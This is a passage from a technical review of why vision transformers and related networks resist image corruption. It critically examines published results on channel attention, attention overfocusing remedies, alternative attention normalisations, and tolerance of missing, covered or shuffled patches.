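Full channel attention lowered the mCE of ViT-S by 4.8 points, and the efficient version lowered it by 8.5. ViT-S uses the same self-attention to mix tokens in all four rows, so the token mixer can't explain the differences. Swin-T also kept its windowed attention and improved by 5.1 points. Switching from ConvFormer to CAFormer, which changes the token mixer, lowered the mCE by only 2.4 to 4.3 points.

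The result for ResNet-50 is even harder to square with the idea that robustness comes from self-attention between tokens, because the network has none. Squeeze-and-excitation lowered its mCE by 6.6 points. Clean accuracy rose by less than one point and accuracy on corrupted images by more than six, so the network became more resistant to corruption and not just better in general. (The paper prints a retention of 46% for the ResNet without squeeze-and-excitation, but its own accuracies give 56%. With squeeze-and-excitation, retention is 63%.)

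However, these methods also let tokens influence each other. They compute channel weights from the whole image, so a distant region can strengthen or weaken a token's channels. This influence is more limited than attention because every token receives the same weights. But like self-attention, and unlike ordinary convolution, it is global and input-dependent. Perhaps a small amount of image-wide information improves robustness considerably, whichever part of the block supplies it.

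The ablations also have weaknesses. FAN-S has 28 million parameters, compared with 22 million for ViT-S, and uses about 15% more compute. The same mCE of 47.7 appears in the paper's comparison with other designs, where the FAN networks include a depthwise convolution. If the ablation used the same network, part of the 8.5 points comes from convolution, which also helped DeiT-Ti.

The gain for ConvNeXt-T is small and uncertain. The paper reports two mCE values for the unmodified network, and the gain is 1.7 points measured from one but only 0.1 measured from the other, 53.2. Zhou and colleagues also discuss the ConvNeXt-T row together with FAN-Hybrid, so self-attention may have replaced some of the convolutions.

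Squeeze-and-excitation did better than full channel self-attention in ViT-S, with an mCE of 50.0 against 51.4, although it doesn't compare channels with each other. The efficient version of channel self-attention did better than both. It takes account of where each channel responds, which should help if the grouping explanation is right, so its 2.3-point advantage over squeeze-and-excitation is the part of the gain that best supports that explanation.

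### ViT-S and a matched ResNet-50

Zhou and colleagues still conclude that self-attention contributes to robustness, and their main comparison is fairer than most. Their ResNet-50 with squeeze-and-excitation and strided convolution, trained with the DeiT recipe, had an mCE of 61.6. ViT-S had an mCE of 56.2 with the same recipe, slightly fewer parameters and almost the same clean accuracy (79.9% against 80.2%). Only the ResNet had channel reweighting, so the comparison favoured it, if anything. With squeeze-and-excitation in both networks, the gap grew from 5.4 to 11.6 points.

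They also point out that distillation lowered ViT-S's mCE from 56.2 to 54.0, and pre-training on a larger dataset lowered it to 54.2, but each raised retention by only about a point. Both changes mostly made the model a better classifier on all images, which leaves more of its robustness to be explained by the architecture.

The architecture includes the stem, though. The coarse patches of ViT-S could account for the whole 5.4-point gap, since switching to coarse patches improved the Robust-ResNets by the equivalent of about five to seven points of mCE.

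### Grouping without a bottleneck

Later studies support the observation that tokens group by object, but suggest that attention doesn't produce this automatically. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) tested whether a small classifier could tell if two tokens belonged to the same object. The classifier was reliable for transformers trained with labels, captions (CLIP) or the self-supervised method DINO, but much less so for a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns to fill in missing patches. All of these networks use self-attention, so the difference must come from training. Removing the same-object signal also made the networks perform worse. This is better evidence of a causal role than a correlation across layers, although it concerns general performance, not robustness to corruption.

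If grouping protects against corruption, a network trained as a masked autoencoder should be less robust than other transformers. Two published results hint at this. Zhou and colleagues list an mCE of 51.7 for MAE-ViT-B at 83.6% clean accuracy, while an ordinarily trained ViT-B had an mCE of 46.4 at 82.0% in the study of high-frequency training by Bai, Yuan and colleagues. But the two mCEs come from different laboratories, and fine-tuning on labels before the ImageNet test may have strengthened the grouping in MAE-ViT-B.

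The groups may also be more local than the clustering account implies. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) tested DINO and CLIP on two image collections and found that the signal that two patches belong to the same object weakens with the distance between them, then levels off above zero. The signal was weaker for large objects, and it separated two objects of the same class less reliably than objects of different classes. Covering part of an object did not affect the signal after Singal controlled for object size.

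A clustering step that compares only content would have no built-in bias towards nearby patches, although Vision Transformer tokens also carry position information. If much of the grouping is local, convolution might also be able to produce it. That would help explain how networks without attention can be just as robust, but Singal tested only transformers and did not use corrupted images.

### Limiting what attention can transmit

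Ordinary transformers don't train with a compression term, but one can add it. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, put an information bottleneck behind each of the 36 attention heads of a small Vision Transformer. Each head's message to a token passes through a noisy code, and the training loss charges for the information in it:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\beta\sum_{\text{messages}} D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,q(z\mid\text{message})\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\,\big]$$

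In this formula, unlike the one by Tishby and colleagues, a larger $\beta$ means stronger compression. At one extreme the patches work independently, and at the other the network behaves almost like an ordinary transformer.

On ImageNet-100, the network classified 69.2% of the images correctly with no attention and 78.2% with ordinary attention. Communicating only about one nat (1.4 bits) for every ten patches raised accuracy by one or two points, and one nat per patch raised it by about two more.

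Under the strongest compression, a single head remained active, and it seemed to send each patch information about whether similar patches occurred elsewhere in the image. Murphy tested this by pasting 4, 16 or 64 copies of a patch into an image, and the head's message grew stronger with the number of copies. The same kind of head emerged in all three training runs. Similarity between patches is therefore one of the first things attention transmits when information is tightly limited, which fits the idea that compression encourages grouping.

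Compression did not make the network more accurate on clean images, and Murphy reports no tests on corrupted ones. If compression causes robustness, retention on corrupted images should rise as the bottleneck tightens, at least over part of the range. Because the bottleneck adds noise during training, which could improve robustness by itself, such tests would need a control, such as a network with equally noisy messages but no penalty on information.

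### Channel attention in robot control

Fu and colleagues applied the FAN argument to robots that act on camera images and written instructions. In these systems, a small network called a projector converts a vision encoder's output into input for a language model. The team replaced an ordinary MLP projector with one that combines an MLP and channel attention, and tested the result under ImageNet-C's corruption types at severities 3 to 5.

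On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in four groups, the average success rate under corruption rose from 58.5% to 79.1%. Performance on clean images was nearly the same, so the gain was in robustness. The gain was largest in the tasks that test object recognition, where success at the highest severity rose from 29.3% to 70.2%. On a second benchmark, CALVIN, the gain at that severity was slight, from 1.44 to 1.51 completed tasks out of five.

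The vision encoder already consisted of transformers, and Fu and colleagues did not change its token mixer. The improvement again came from processing channels differently. The new projector also went through an extra stage of training on images and text, and the comparison doesn't include an ordinary projector of the same size that went through the same stage. Some of the gain could therefore come from the extra training.

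Their derivation applies the clustering argument to channels instead of tokens. The formula contains a softmax, as in the 2022 paper, if each channel must belong to exactly one cluster, and a sigmoid if a channel may belong to several clusters or none. The sigmoid version reached 79.1% success on corrupted LIBERO images, compared with 62.8% for the softmax version.

Fu and colleagues take this as confirmation that channels don't compete, but the softmax version also did worse than the sigmoid version on clean images. It scored 89.6% against 96.6% on LIBERO, and completed only 0.46 tasks against 4.17 on CALVIN, so it had barely learned the CALVIN task. The result is therefore weak evidence of which version filters noise better. Either formula can also be justified under the theory by changing an assumption, so the theory doesn't predict which one will work.

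## Attention maps that fix on a few tokens

Self-attention computes its weights from the image, so corruption can change which tokens the network attends to. Convolution doesn't have this problem because its filters are fixed. Attention could therefore be a weak point in a transformer even if the network as a whole is robust.

In some trained transformers, a few tokens receive most of the attention in the deeper layers, and noise changes which tokens these are. Methods that spread attention more widely lower the mCE by about two points. Steadier attention is probably not the reason, because some networks with steadier maps make more errors on corrupted images.

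### Vertical lines in the attention matrix

In *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) plotted the attention matrix for the last layer of FAN-B-Hybrid, the base size of the FAN-Hybrid network, with one row per output token and one column per input token. Almost every row had its high weights in the same few columns, so the plot showed vertical lines. Guo and colleagues use the term token overfocusing for this pattern, in which nearly all output tokens rely on the same few input tokens.

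When they added Gaussian noise to the image, the lines moved to different columns. To measure such shifts across ImageNet, they compared the attention weights $a$ for a clean image with the weights $a'$ for its corrupted version, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,a')=\frac{\sum_j a_j a'_j}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert a'\rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 if the two sets of weights are proportional and 0 if they fall on entirely different tokens. FAN-B-Hybrid's similarity was very low, although the values appear only in a chart.

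Overfocusing is more common in deeper layers. In Guo, Stutz and Schiele's supplementary materials (2023), it becomes steadily clearer from the seventh of the 16 layers onwards, and all the deep layers focus on the same tokens. Overfocusing is worse in RVT-B, the transformer that Mao and colleagues developed from their experiments with DeiT-Ti. Attention in RVT-B often relies on fewer than five tokens.

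Studies of "attention sinks" describe much the same pattern. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) defines a sink as a token on which at least 90% of tokens place at least half of their attention. It also measures the sink's value vector, which determines what the sink contributes to the output. In a large self-supervised transformer with four extra tokens that represent no part of the image, those tokens received nearly all the attention, and most sinks had small value vectors.

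This matters for the cosine measure because an attention layer outputs $\sum_j a_j v_j$, so a token whose value $v_j$ is close to zero adds almost nothing even with a large weight. Suppose the weights on four tokens are 0.9, 0, 0.05 and 0.05 for a clean image and 0, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 for a noisy one. Their cosine similarity is about 0.006. But if the first two tokens have values of zero and the other two keep their values, the output is the same for both images. Large shifts in attention could therefore be harmless in some heads, and comparing the layers' outputs would better test whether noise disrupts them.

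### Two remedies for overfocusing

Guo and colleagues' first remedy, token-aware average pooling, mixes each token with its neighbours before attention:

1. A small convolutional network predicts $K$ weights for each token.
2. The layer averages the token's neighbourhood in $K$ ways. The first leaves the token unchanged, and the others sample positions that are further and further apart.
3. The layer adds up the $K$ results using the predicted weights.

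For token $i$, with $d$ as the spacing, this gives

$$x'_i=\sum_{d=0}^{K-1}w_{i,d}\,\text{AvgPool}_d(x)_i$$

Attention then operates on $x'$ instead of $x$. A token with little useful information can gain some from its neighbours, so attention has more useful tokens to draw on. With $K=4$, pooling adds only about 2% to the compute of an attention layer.

The second remedy, the attention diversification loss, changes the training objective so that different output tokens attend to different input tokens. For $N$ tokens, it first sets all weights below $\tau/N$ to zero, because many tiny weights would make any two rows look similar. It then compares each remaining row $\hat A_i$ with the average row $\bar A$:

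$$\mathcal L_{\text{ADL}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat A_i\cdot\bar A}{\lVert\hat A_i\rVert\,\lVert\bar A\rVert}$$

Comparing each row with the average row takes much less computation than comparing every pair. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus $\lambda$ times this term, averaged over all layers. Guo and colleagues use $\lambda=1$ and $\tau=2$, which keeps only weights at least twice as large as an even share.

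The loss is 1 if all rows are identical and $1/\sqrt N$, or about 0.07 with 196 tokens, if each token attends only to itself. The network can therefore reduce the loss by mixing tokens less. Something like this happened in training, where the loss produced attention matrices with most of their weight on the diagonal, where each token attends to itself. With both remedies, the diagonal widened to include nearby tokens. The network still mixed tokens, since only two of the eight heads in the last layer were diagonal and the other six spread their attention across the image.

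### Results on four backbones

The table gives mCE, with clean accuracy in brackets. Guo and colleagues tested the remedies separately on only two of the four networks.

| Network | Unchanged | Pooling | Diversification loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVT-B | 46.8 (82.6) | 45.5 (83.0) | 45.2 (82.6) | 44.7 (83.1) |
| FAN-B-Hybrid | 46.1 (83.9) | 44.9 (84.3) | 44.4 (84.0) | 43.7 (84.3) |
| DeiT-B | 48.5 (82.0) | not given | not given | 46.6 (82.4) |
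| Swin-B | 54.4 (83.4) | not given | not given | 51.9 (84.0) |

Together, the remedies lower the mCE by 1.9 to 2.5 points, more than half the average gap between ConvFormer and CAFormer. The diversification loss hardly changes clean accuracy, so its benefit seems specific to corrupted images.

Scores from different laboratories vary by about as much as these gains. The normally trained Swin-B and ViT-B of Bai, Yuan and colleagues scored slightly better than the improved Swin-B and DeiT-B in the table. If the baseline scores for DeiT-B and Swin-B came from another team's test pipeline, the gains on these two networks could partly reflect differences in testing. The FAN-B-Hybrid comparison is probably more reliable, because Guo and colleagues report all four versions separately for each corruption type.

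They also chose their settings using ImageNet-C, so the gains would probably be somewhat smaller on other corruptions. The diversification loss improved FAN-B-Hybrid by 1.7 points with $\tau=2$, but by only 0.6 with $\tau=3$.

The remedies also helped in real bad weather and darkness. When FAN-B-Hybrid was fine-tuned on street scenes, using both remedies raised its overlap score on photographs taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night, from 60.6 to 63.6. It improved most at night, from 45.9 to 51.0, and least in fog, from 64.0 to 64.5.

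### Whether the pooling acts as smoothing

Average pooling is a low-pass filter, so token-aware pooling might help only because it smooths the features. Guo and colleagues tested this by putting ordinary average pooling, with the same weights for every token, before attention in FAN-B-Hybrid. This lowered the mCE from 46.1 to 45.6 with 3-by-3 pooling and to 45.5 with 5-by-5 pooling. Token-aware pooling lowered it to 44.9, so smoothing alone might explain about half of its benefit.

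Plain pooling also reduced clean accuracy, by 0.3 points for the smaller window and 1.2 for the larger. The mCE still fell, so smoothing made the network more resistant to corruption specifically. The effect is small, but the network already had an attention mechanism that could smooth its features.

At first, the results by corruption type look like evidence for smoothing. The table gives FAN-B-Hybrid's errors relative to AlexNet's, averaged within each group of corruptions.

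| Corruption | Unchanged | Pooling | Diversification loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 38.7 | 35.5 | 34.9 | 33.4 |
| Blur | 54.5 | 54.6 | 53.8 | 53.0 |
| Weather | 39.5 | 38.8 | 38.4 | 37.5 |
| Digital | 50.2 | 48.6 | 47.7 | 47.7 |

Token-aware pooling lowers the error on noise by 3.2 points but doesn't help with blur overall, and it raises the error on defocus and glass blur by about a point, as a smoothing filter should. However, a large improvement on noise is not good evidence of smoothing, because the diversification loss also helps most with noise, although it adds no pooling and encourages tokens to keep more of their own information.

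### Whether steadier maps cause the lower error

Both remedies made attention more stable under corruption. Pooling raised the similarity between attention maps for clean and corrupted images, the diversification loss raised it much more, and using both raised it further. The mCE improved in the same order, as one would expect if more stable attention reduced errors.

Diagonal attention maps change little under corruption, almost by definition. If every token attended only to itself, the cosine similarity between clean and corrupted maps would be exactly 1, however many mistakes the network made. Guo and colleagues suggest that the diagonal pattern helps because tokens keep most of their own information when they take in information from others. If so, steadier maps would be a side effect of mixing tokens less.

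Mixing weights that stay steady under corruption also aren't enough to make a network robust. Spatial MLPs and ConvFormer have fixed mixing weights, which corruption can't change, but spatial MLPs are less robust than DeiT-S, and ConvFormer is less robust than CAFormer.

Guo and colleagues also tested where the pooling works best. It lowered the mCE by 0.4 points when applied to the first 30% of layers, where overfocusing is mild, and by 1.1 points when applied to the remaining 70%, where it is stronger. The second group has more than twice as many layers, so the benefit per layer is similar, and the result supports their explanation less than it seems to.

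A more direct test would run a network on a corrupted image with the attention weights from the clean version. If accuracy rose a lot, shifts in attention would be a major cause of errors, whereas if it barely changed, the damage would be mostly in the features that attention combines.

### Attention as sparse reconstruction

Shi, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Attention Emerges from Recurrent Sparse Reconstruction*, replaced self-attention with a mechanism called VARS. Their inspiration was human vision, where feedback between neurons helps group related features and suppress distractions. VARS rebuilds the feature map $x$ from a dictionary $P$ of templates, using as few templates as possible. It looks for the code $u$ that minimises

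$$\tfrac12\lVert Pu-x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert u\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second pushes the entries of $u$ towards zero. The layer then outputs $Pu+x$.

To find the code, VARS starts with $u=P^\top x$, which measures how well each template matches the input. It then repeats the update

$$u\leftarrow S_{\lambda/L}\!\left(u-\tfrac1L\big(P^\top Pu-P^\top x\big)\right)$$

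where $L$ is the largest singular value of $P^\top P$. The part in brackets corrects the code to reduce the reconstruction error. The function $S_t$ then moves every entry towards zero by $t$, and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. With $t=0.3$, for example, an entry of 1 becomes 0.7 and an entry of 0.2 disappears. Faint matches, which may come from noise or background, therefore drop out.

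Self-attention is closely related to VARS. If VARS takes its templates from the image's own tokens and skips the updates and the sparsity term, its output is $PP^\top x+x$. This resembles attention with identical queries and keys, apart from the value matrix and the normalisation of the weights.

Shi and colleagues tested a static dictionary that is the same for every image, a dynamic one computed from the image, and a combination of the two. They used very small networks, and changed the DeiT and RVT baselines by adding a convolutional stem and an approximation of attention that needs less compute. The table gives mCE, with clean accuracy in brackets.

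| Network | Original mixer | Static VARS | Dynamic VARS | Combined VARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, modified | 67.0 (74.7) | 69.8 (73.7) | 64.9 (75.6) | 62.5 (76.5) |
| RVT, modified | 60.4 (77.6) | 61.8 (76.8) | 58.7 (78.2) | 58.3 (78.4) |
| GFNet | 65.9 (74.6) | 63.5 (74.1) | 58.6 (77.8) | 57.4 (78.2) |

The combined version lowers the mCE of all three networks, but for RVT, VARS only recovers the performance lost when the network was modified. The original RVT, with ordinary attention, has an mCE of 58.2 and the same clean accuracy as the best VARS version.

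The gain for GFNet is larger, but the combined version has 10.4 million parameters instead of 7.5 million and needs almost 50% more compute. GFNet's baseline scores are also identical to those of the unmodified network, so the VARS versions may be the only ones with a convolutional stem. Adding that stem alone made DeiT-Ti more robust.

Judging by the published examples, all three versions of VARS tended to produce steadier attention maps under corruption than self-attention did, though the static version's maps were less sharp. However, the static version's mCE was higher than self-attention's, by 2.8 points in DeiT and 1.4 points in RVT. Its lower clean accuracy explains part of the difference, but steadier maps did not make these networks more robust.

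In RVT, the static version's maps also matched the outlines of objects better than self-attention's maps did, with an overlap score of 43.3 against 39.9. They came closest of all the versions' maps to where people look in photographs. A network can therefore make more errors on corrupted images even when its attention maps are steady, cover the object and resemble human attention.

Sparsity may not be very important to VARS either, because accuracy on ImageNet-C changed little when Shi and colleagues varied $\lambda$. The number of updates mattered more. Three to five gave similar results, and one or seven did worse.

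### Five ways to set the attention weights

Another way to prevent overfocusing is to change how attention normalises its weights. With softmax, every token can place most of its attention on the same token. Doubly stochastic attention prevents this by requiring each column of the attention matrix, as well as each row, to add up to one.

It meets this condition by rescaling the rows and columns in turn, a procedure known as Sinkhorn's algorithm. A fully overfocused matrix becomes a plain average:

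$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.9&0.1\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

In this example, removing the vertical line also produces the strongest possible smoothing, so either effect could explain a benefit from doubly stochastic attention.

*Your Attention Matters* compares it with softmax, sigmoid, linear and cosine attention in a seven-layer Vision Transformer. Sigmoid attention sets each token's weight separately, so raising one doesn't lower the others. Cosine attention uses the angle between query and key and allows negative weights. The datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet. The table gives retention in percent, calculated from the published accuracies.

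| Attention | CIFAR-10, foggy test | CIFAR-100, foggy test | Imagenette, foggy test | CIFAR-10, foggy training and test | CIFAR-100, foggy training and test | Imagenette, foggy training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 75.6 | 51.5 | 81.8 | 92.0 | 80.0 | 94.8 |
| Sigmoid | 70.4 | 41.7 | 72.1 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 92.6 |
| Linear | 76.3 | 39.1 | 76.3 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 96.1 |
| Cosine | 72.0 | 51.6 | 74.5 | 92.1 | 78.1 | 91.8 |
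| Doubly stochastic | 76.4 | 49.0 | 84.3 | 95.5 | 81.9 | 99.9 |

Doubly stochastic attention has the highest retention in five of these six conditions. It also leads slightly on all three datasets when only the training images are foggy. Its advantage is clearest when both training and test images are foggy, but that condition measures how well a network learns from foggy images, not how well it handles a corruption absent from its training data.

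When only the test images are foggy, as in ImageNet-C, the results are less convincing. Doubly stochastic attention is nearly tied with linear attention on CIFAR-10, ahead of softmax by 2.5 points on Imagenette, and behind softmax by 2.5 points on CIFAR-100. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of this size could be due to chance. On CIFAR-100, softmax also classifies more foggy images correctly, 33.5% versus 29%.

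The researchers tuned the architecture separately for each type of attention, so the networks differ in more than their attention. On Imagenette, the doubly stochastic network has tokens twice as wide as the softmax network's and a channel MLP eight times as wide, which gives each block roughly eight times as many weights. Size alone doesn't guarantee high retention, since the sigmoid network has the same dimensions as the doubly stochastic one and does worst with a foggy test set, but the size difference makes the comparison with softmax hard to interpret.

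Linear attention's failures on CIFAR seem to come from a training problem rather than sensitivity to fog. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 1%, while guessing among the ten categories would give 10%, and the researchers attribute this to unstable gradients.

They used fog because the five types of attention had performed similarly in early tests with Gaussian noise. That similarity is a problem for the overfocusing explanation, because Guo and colleagues found that noise made attention jump to different tokens and that their remedies helped most against noise. If overfocusing were a major cause of errors on noisy images, doubly stochastic attention should have outperformed the other types in those tests.

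However, the columns may not have been fully balanced. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) found that attention matrices became effectively doubly stochastic after 50 rounds of rescaling. *Your Attention Matters* allowed at most 20 rounds on CIFAR-10 and six on the other datasets. The number needed depends on how widely the scores vary, so fewer than 50 may have been enough.

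### Subtracting attention from irrelevant tokens

van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, also found that an ordinary Vision Transformer concentrates its attention on a few tokens, and that these often lie outside the object. Their method computes the usual softmax weights $A^+$ and a second set, $A^-$, that applies softmax to the scores with their signs reversed. The second set is largest for the tokens that match least. The method then subtracts one from the other:

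$$\tilde A_{ij}=\max\!\left(A^+_{ij}-\alpha A^-_{ij},\,\epsilon\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number, and the network learns the strength $\alpha$, starting from 1. Finally, each row is rescaled to sum to 1. For three tokens with scores of 1, 0.5 and −1.5, softmax gives weights of 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05. With $\alpha=1$, inhibition changes them to 0.68, 0.32 and almost 0.

van der Wal and colleagues trained a small ViT and DeiT-S with and without inhibition. On both ImageNet-C and a second set of corruptions, the inhibited networks had the lowest relative mCE, which measures the accuracy lost to corruption. Clean accuracy was almost unchanged, at 79.0% against 78.9% for the ViT and 80.1% against 79.9% for DeiT-S. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come from a better classifier overall.

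This is one of the better-controlled changes to attention, because it adds almost no parameters or compute and both versions of each network used the same training settings. The ViT comparison also includes a differential transformer, which subtracts one attention map from another, each computed from separate queries and keys. The differential transformer reached 79.1% accuracy on clean images, slightly higher than the inhibited ViT, but lost more accuracy under corruption.

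Inhibition changes attention differently from the diversification loss. Training with inhibition narrowed the range of attention scores, so attention no longer fixed on single tokens and concentrated more on the object. If most output tokens attend to the same object, their rows in the attention map may still be similar, which the diversification loss would penalise. Reducing the fixation on single tokens may therefore matter more than making the rows different, although van der Wal and colleagues did not measure row similarity.

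## Missing, covered and shuffled patches

Noise, fog and compression usually affect a whole image, but an object in the foreground hides only part of it. Self-attention should have its clearest advantage when only part of an image is damaged, because it can give the damaged patches little weight and use the intact ones.

Attention probably helps with partial damage, but much of DeiT's large lead over ResNet-50 on images with missing patches seems to come from training and other design choices. Tolerance of missing patches also predicts ImageNet-C error poorly, and tolerance of shuffled patches can be a sign of fragile features.

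### Why partial damage is different

Suppose a token gives four tokens equal scores, so each has a weight of 0.25. If damage lowers the score of one of them by 3, its weight falls to

$$\frac{e^{-3}}{3+e^{-3}}\approx 0.016$$

and it contributes almost nothing. If damage lowers all four scores by 3, every weight is 0.25 again, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Attention can shift weight away from bad patches only when better ones remain, and most ImageNet-C corruptions leave few.

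A convolution filter with a weight of 0.25 on the damaged token keeps that weight in both cases. A convolutional network can still limit the damage, for example through activation functions that set weak responses to zero.

### Dropping patches from DeiT and ResNet-50

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, blacked out some of the 196 patches of each ImageNet validation image. With a random half of the patches missing, DeiT-S classified 70% of the images correctly and ResNet-50 only 0.1%. DeiT-B classified 37% correctly with 90% of the patches missing.

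They also removed patches from the main object or from the background, which they distinguished with a self-supervised transformer. DeiT-B's accuracy was 81.7% on intact images and 75.5% with a random half of the patches missing. Removing half of the foreground or half of the background lowered accuracy to about 68% in one case and 71% in the other, but the paper's caption confuses the two cases. The transformers beat ResNet-50 in both tests.

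Naseer and colleagues credit attention, because the deeper layers of DeiT-B attended mainly to the intact parts of the image. DeiT-B's final features also changed less when half the patches were missing. Their correlation with the features of the intact image was 0.77, compared with 0.13 for ResNet-50.

However, 0.1% is no better than guessing among a thousand categories, which is surprisingly low for a half-visible image. Another of their experiments suggests that the black areas themselves lower ResNet-50's accuracy. They shrank each image to 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224-pixel square, so the whole object was visible. DeiT-S classified 62.9% of these images correctly and ResNet-50 only 5.4%.

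*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) gives examples of this. With 75 patches blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards unrelated categories such as crossword and jigsaw puzzle. ViT-S kept its original answer or gave a reasonable one, but the researchers had deleted the tokens for its missing patches instead of blacking the patches out, and a standard ResNet can't drop patches this way.

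### Corrupting some of the patches

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) made a fairer comparison by training ResNets with the same recipe as DeiTs of similar size. They applied the 15 standard corruptions at the highest severity to randomly chosen patches. The table gives the percentage of images that each network misclassified, out of 10,000 that both networks in the pair had classified correctly when clean.

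| Corrupted patches (of 196) | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | ResNet-18 | DeiT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 96 | 18.2 | 7.4 | 31.6 | 14.6 |
| 160 | 43.4 | 22.1 | 56.4 | 35.8 |
| 196 | 49.8 | 38.9 | 61.3 | 55.9 |

Corrupting a few patches, such as four, hardly affected any of the networks. With 96 corrupted patches, DeiT-S made well under half as many errors as ResNet-50, but with all 196 corrupted it made 78% as many. Compared with corrupting all 196, leaving 36 patches clean lowered the error rate by 16.8 points for DeiT-S and 6.4 for ResNet-50. Among the smaller networks, it lowered the error rate by 20.1 points for DeiT-Ti and 4.9 for ResNet-18. One would expect this if attention shifts weight to the intact patches.

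Example images also support this. When corrupted patches covered the main object, DeiT attended to them less, and when they lay in the background, most of its attention stayed on the object. ResNet's feature maps looked almost the same as for clean images, which Gu and colleagues take to mean that it processes corrupted patches like normal ones. However, they used a different visualisation method for each type of network and did not measure the effect over many images. They also found that a patch designed to fool DeiT could attract its attention, so attention doesn't always shift away from altered patches.

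DeiT's stem could also explain part of the result. The corrupted squares lined up exactly with DeiT's patches, so every clean patch became a clean token. ResNet's overlapping filters mix pixels across the borders, so damage can spread into clean areas. DeiT still beat ResNet-50 when Naseer and colleagues removed squares that did not line up with its patches, so alignment isn't the whole explanation. Repeating the experiment with a Robust-ResNet would better separate the effect of the stem from that of attention.

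### Training on covered images

Two augmentations in DeiT's training recipe, CutMix and random erasing, hide parts of the images. Naseer and colleagues list their ResNet-50 as trained without augmentation, so of the two models, only DeiT was trained on partly hidden images.

Bai and colleagues showed that training augmentation can have a large effect on accuracy under patch attacks. They placed up to four textured patches on each image, covering at most 10% of it, and optimised the patches to fool the network. ResNet-50 classified 19.7% of these images correctly and DeiT-S 47.7%. Adding CutMix to ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and adding RandAug raised it further to 52.4%. With ten patches, the ResNet trained with both augmentations was still 5.6 percentage points ahead of DeiT-S.

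This test is adversarial, so its results may not apply to ordinary obstructions. But the 28-point lead disappeared without any change to ResNet-50's architecture, so the original gap is very poor evidence that attention makes networks more robust.

Two other studies also suggest that training affects how well models tolerate missing patches. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) reports that both ViT-S and ResNet-50 became considerably more tolerant after either training with augmentations that remove patches or pre-training on images with hidden patches. In *TransMix* (2021), changing how DeiT-S was trained improved its accuracy at every level of patch removal, especially when more than 70% of the image was missing.

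### ConvNeXt and Swin

ConvNeXt and Swin are a better comparison than ResNet-50 and DeiT because they are similar in size, compute, clean accuracy and training recipe. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, 2022) repeated the patch-dropping test with five such pairs. ConvNeXt did not collapse as ResNet-50 had. Swin was slightly better when less than half the image was missing, and much better when more was missing.

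Malik and colleagues, who used unusually easy test images, also found large differences among convolutional networks. With half of the 16-pixel patches missing, ResNet-50 classified 2.4% of images correctly, ConvNeXt-T 70.1% and ConvNeXt-B 88.8%. The transformers ViT-B and Swin-B reached 89.2% and 93.3%. Since ConvNeXt-B nearly matched ViT-B without using attention, most of the gap between ResNet-50 and the transformers has other causes.

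Black squares are unrealistic, so Ruiz and colleagues also rendered 3D kitchen scenes in which one object passes in front of another. Accuracy fell steeply for both types of network. Every Swin model did better than its ConvNeXt counterpart when the obstruction was greatest, but the differences were otherwise small.

In *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*, Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023) instead replaced some patches with patches from other images. ConvNeXt lost much more accuracy than Swin, which they called an "incontrovertible difference" between the two kinds of network. They then retrained both with Patch Mixing, an augmentation that makes the same kind of replacement in training images. ConvNeXt then did about as well on this test as the original Swin, while Swin hardly improved.

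Training removed less of the gap on images with whole objects pasted over them, such as drones, skateboards and popcorn:

| Network | Original training (%) | With Patch Mixing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 47.6 | 48.9 |
| Swin-T | 56.5 | 57.2 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 49.4 | 50.1 |
| Swin-S | 60.4 | 60.2 |

Patch Mixing helped ConvNeXt handle square patches but not obstructions of other shapes. Swin led it by eight to ten points after the same augmentation, which is some of the best evidence that Swin's architecture helps with hidden objects. Attention is a plausible reason. The advantage may not carry over to real scenes. On photographs of household objects partly hidden by wood or cardboard, Swin-T led ConvNeXt-T by 41.9% to 40.4% with the original training, but ConvNeXt-S led Swin-S by 48.4% to 44.3%.

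### Shuffled patches

Naseer and colleagues also cut images into grids of different sizes and shuffled the pieces. DeiT kept more of its accuracy than the convolutional networks, though the results appear only in a chart. DeiT's accuracy peaked when the image had 196 pieces, because each piece then matched one of its patches. Some coarser grids cut through patches and damaged the tokens.

This tolerance follows from how attention works, and doesn't require it to pick out good patches. If $\Pi$ is a matrix that reorders the tokens, then

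$$\text{Attention}(\Pi X)=\Pi\,\text{Attention}(X)$$

so attention produces the same outputs in a new order. Channel MLPs don't depend on the order either. DeiT learns where patches belong only from position information that it adds to the tokens at the start. Without that information, Naseer and colleagues found, the network tolerated shuffling even better.

A spatial MLP can also handle reordered patches if the order is the same for every image, because it can learn its weights for the new positions. *MLP-Mixer* (2021) reports that using one such reordering in both training and testing made no difference to Mixer-B/16. A different random order in each image is harder to handle.

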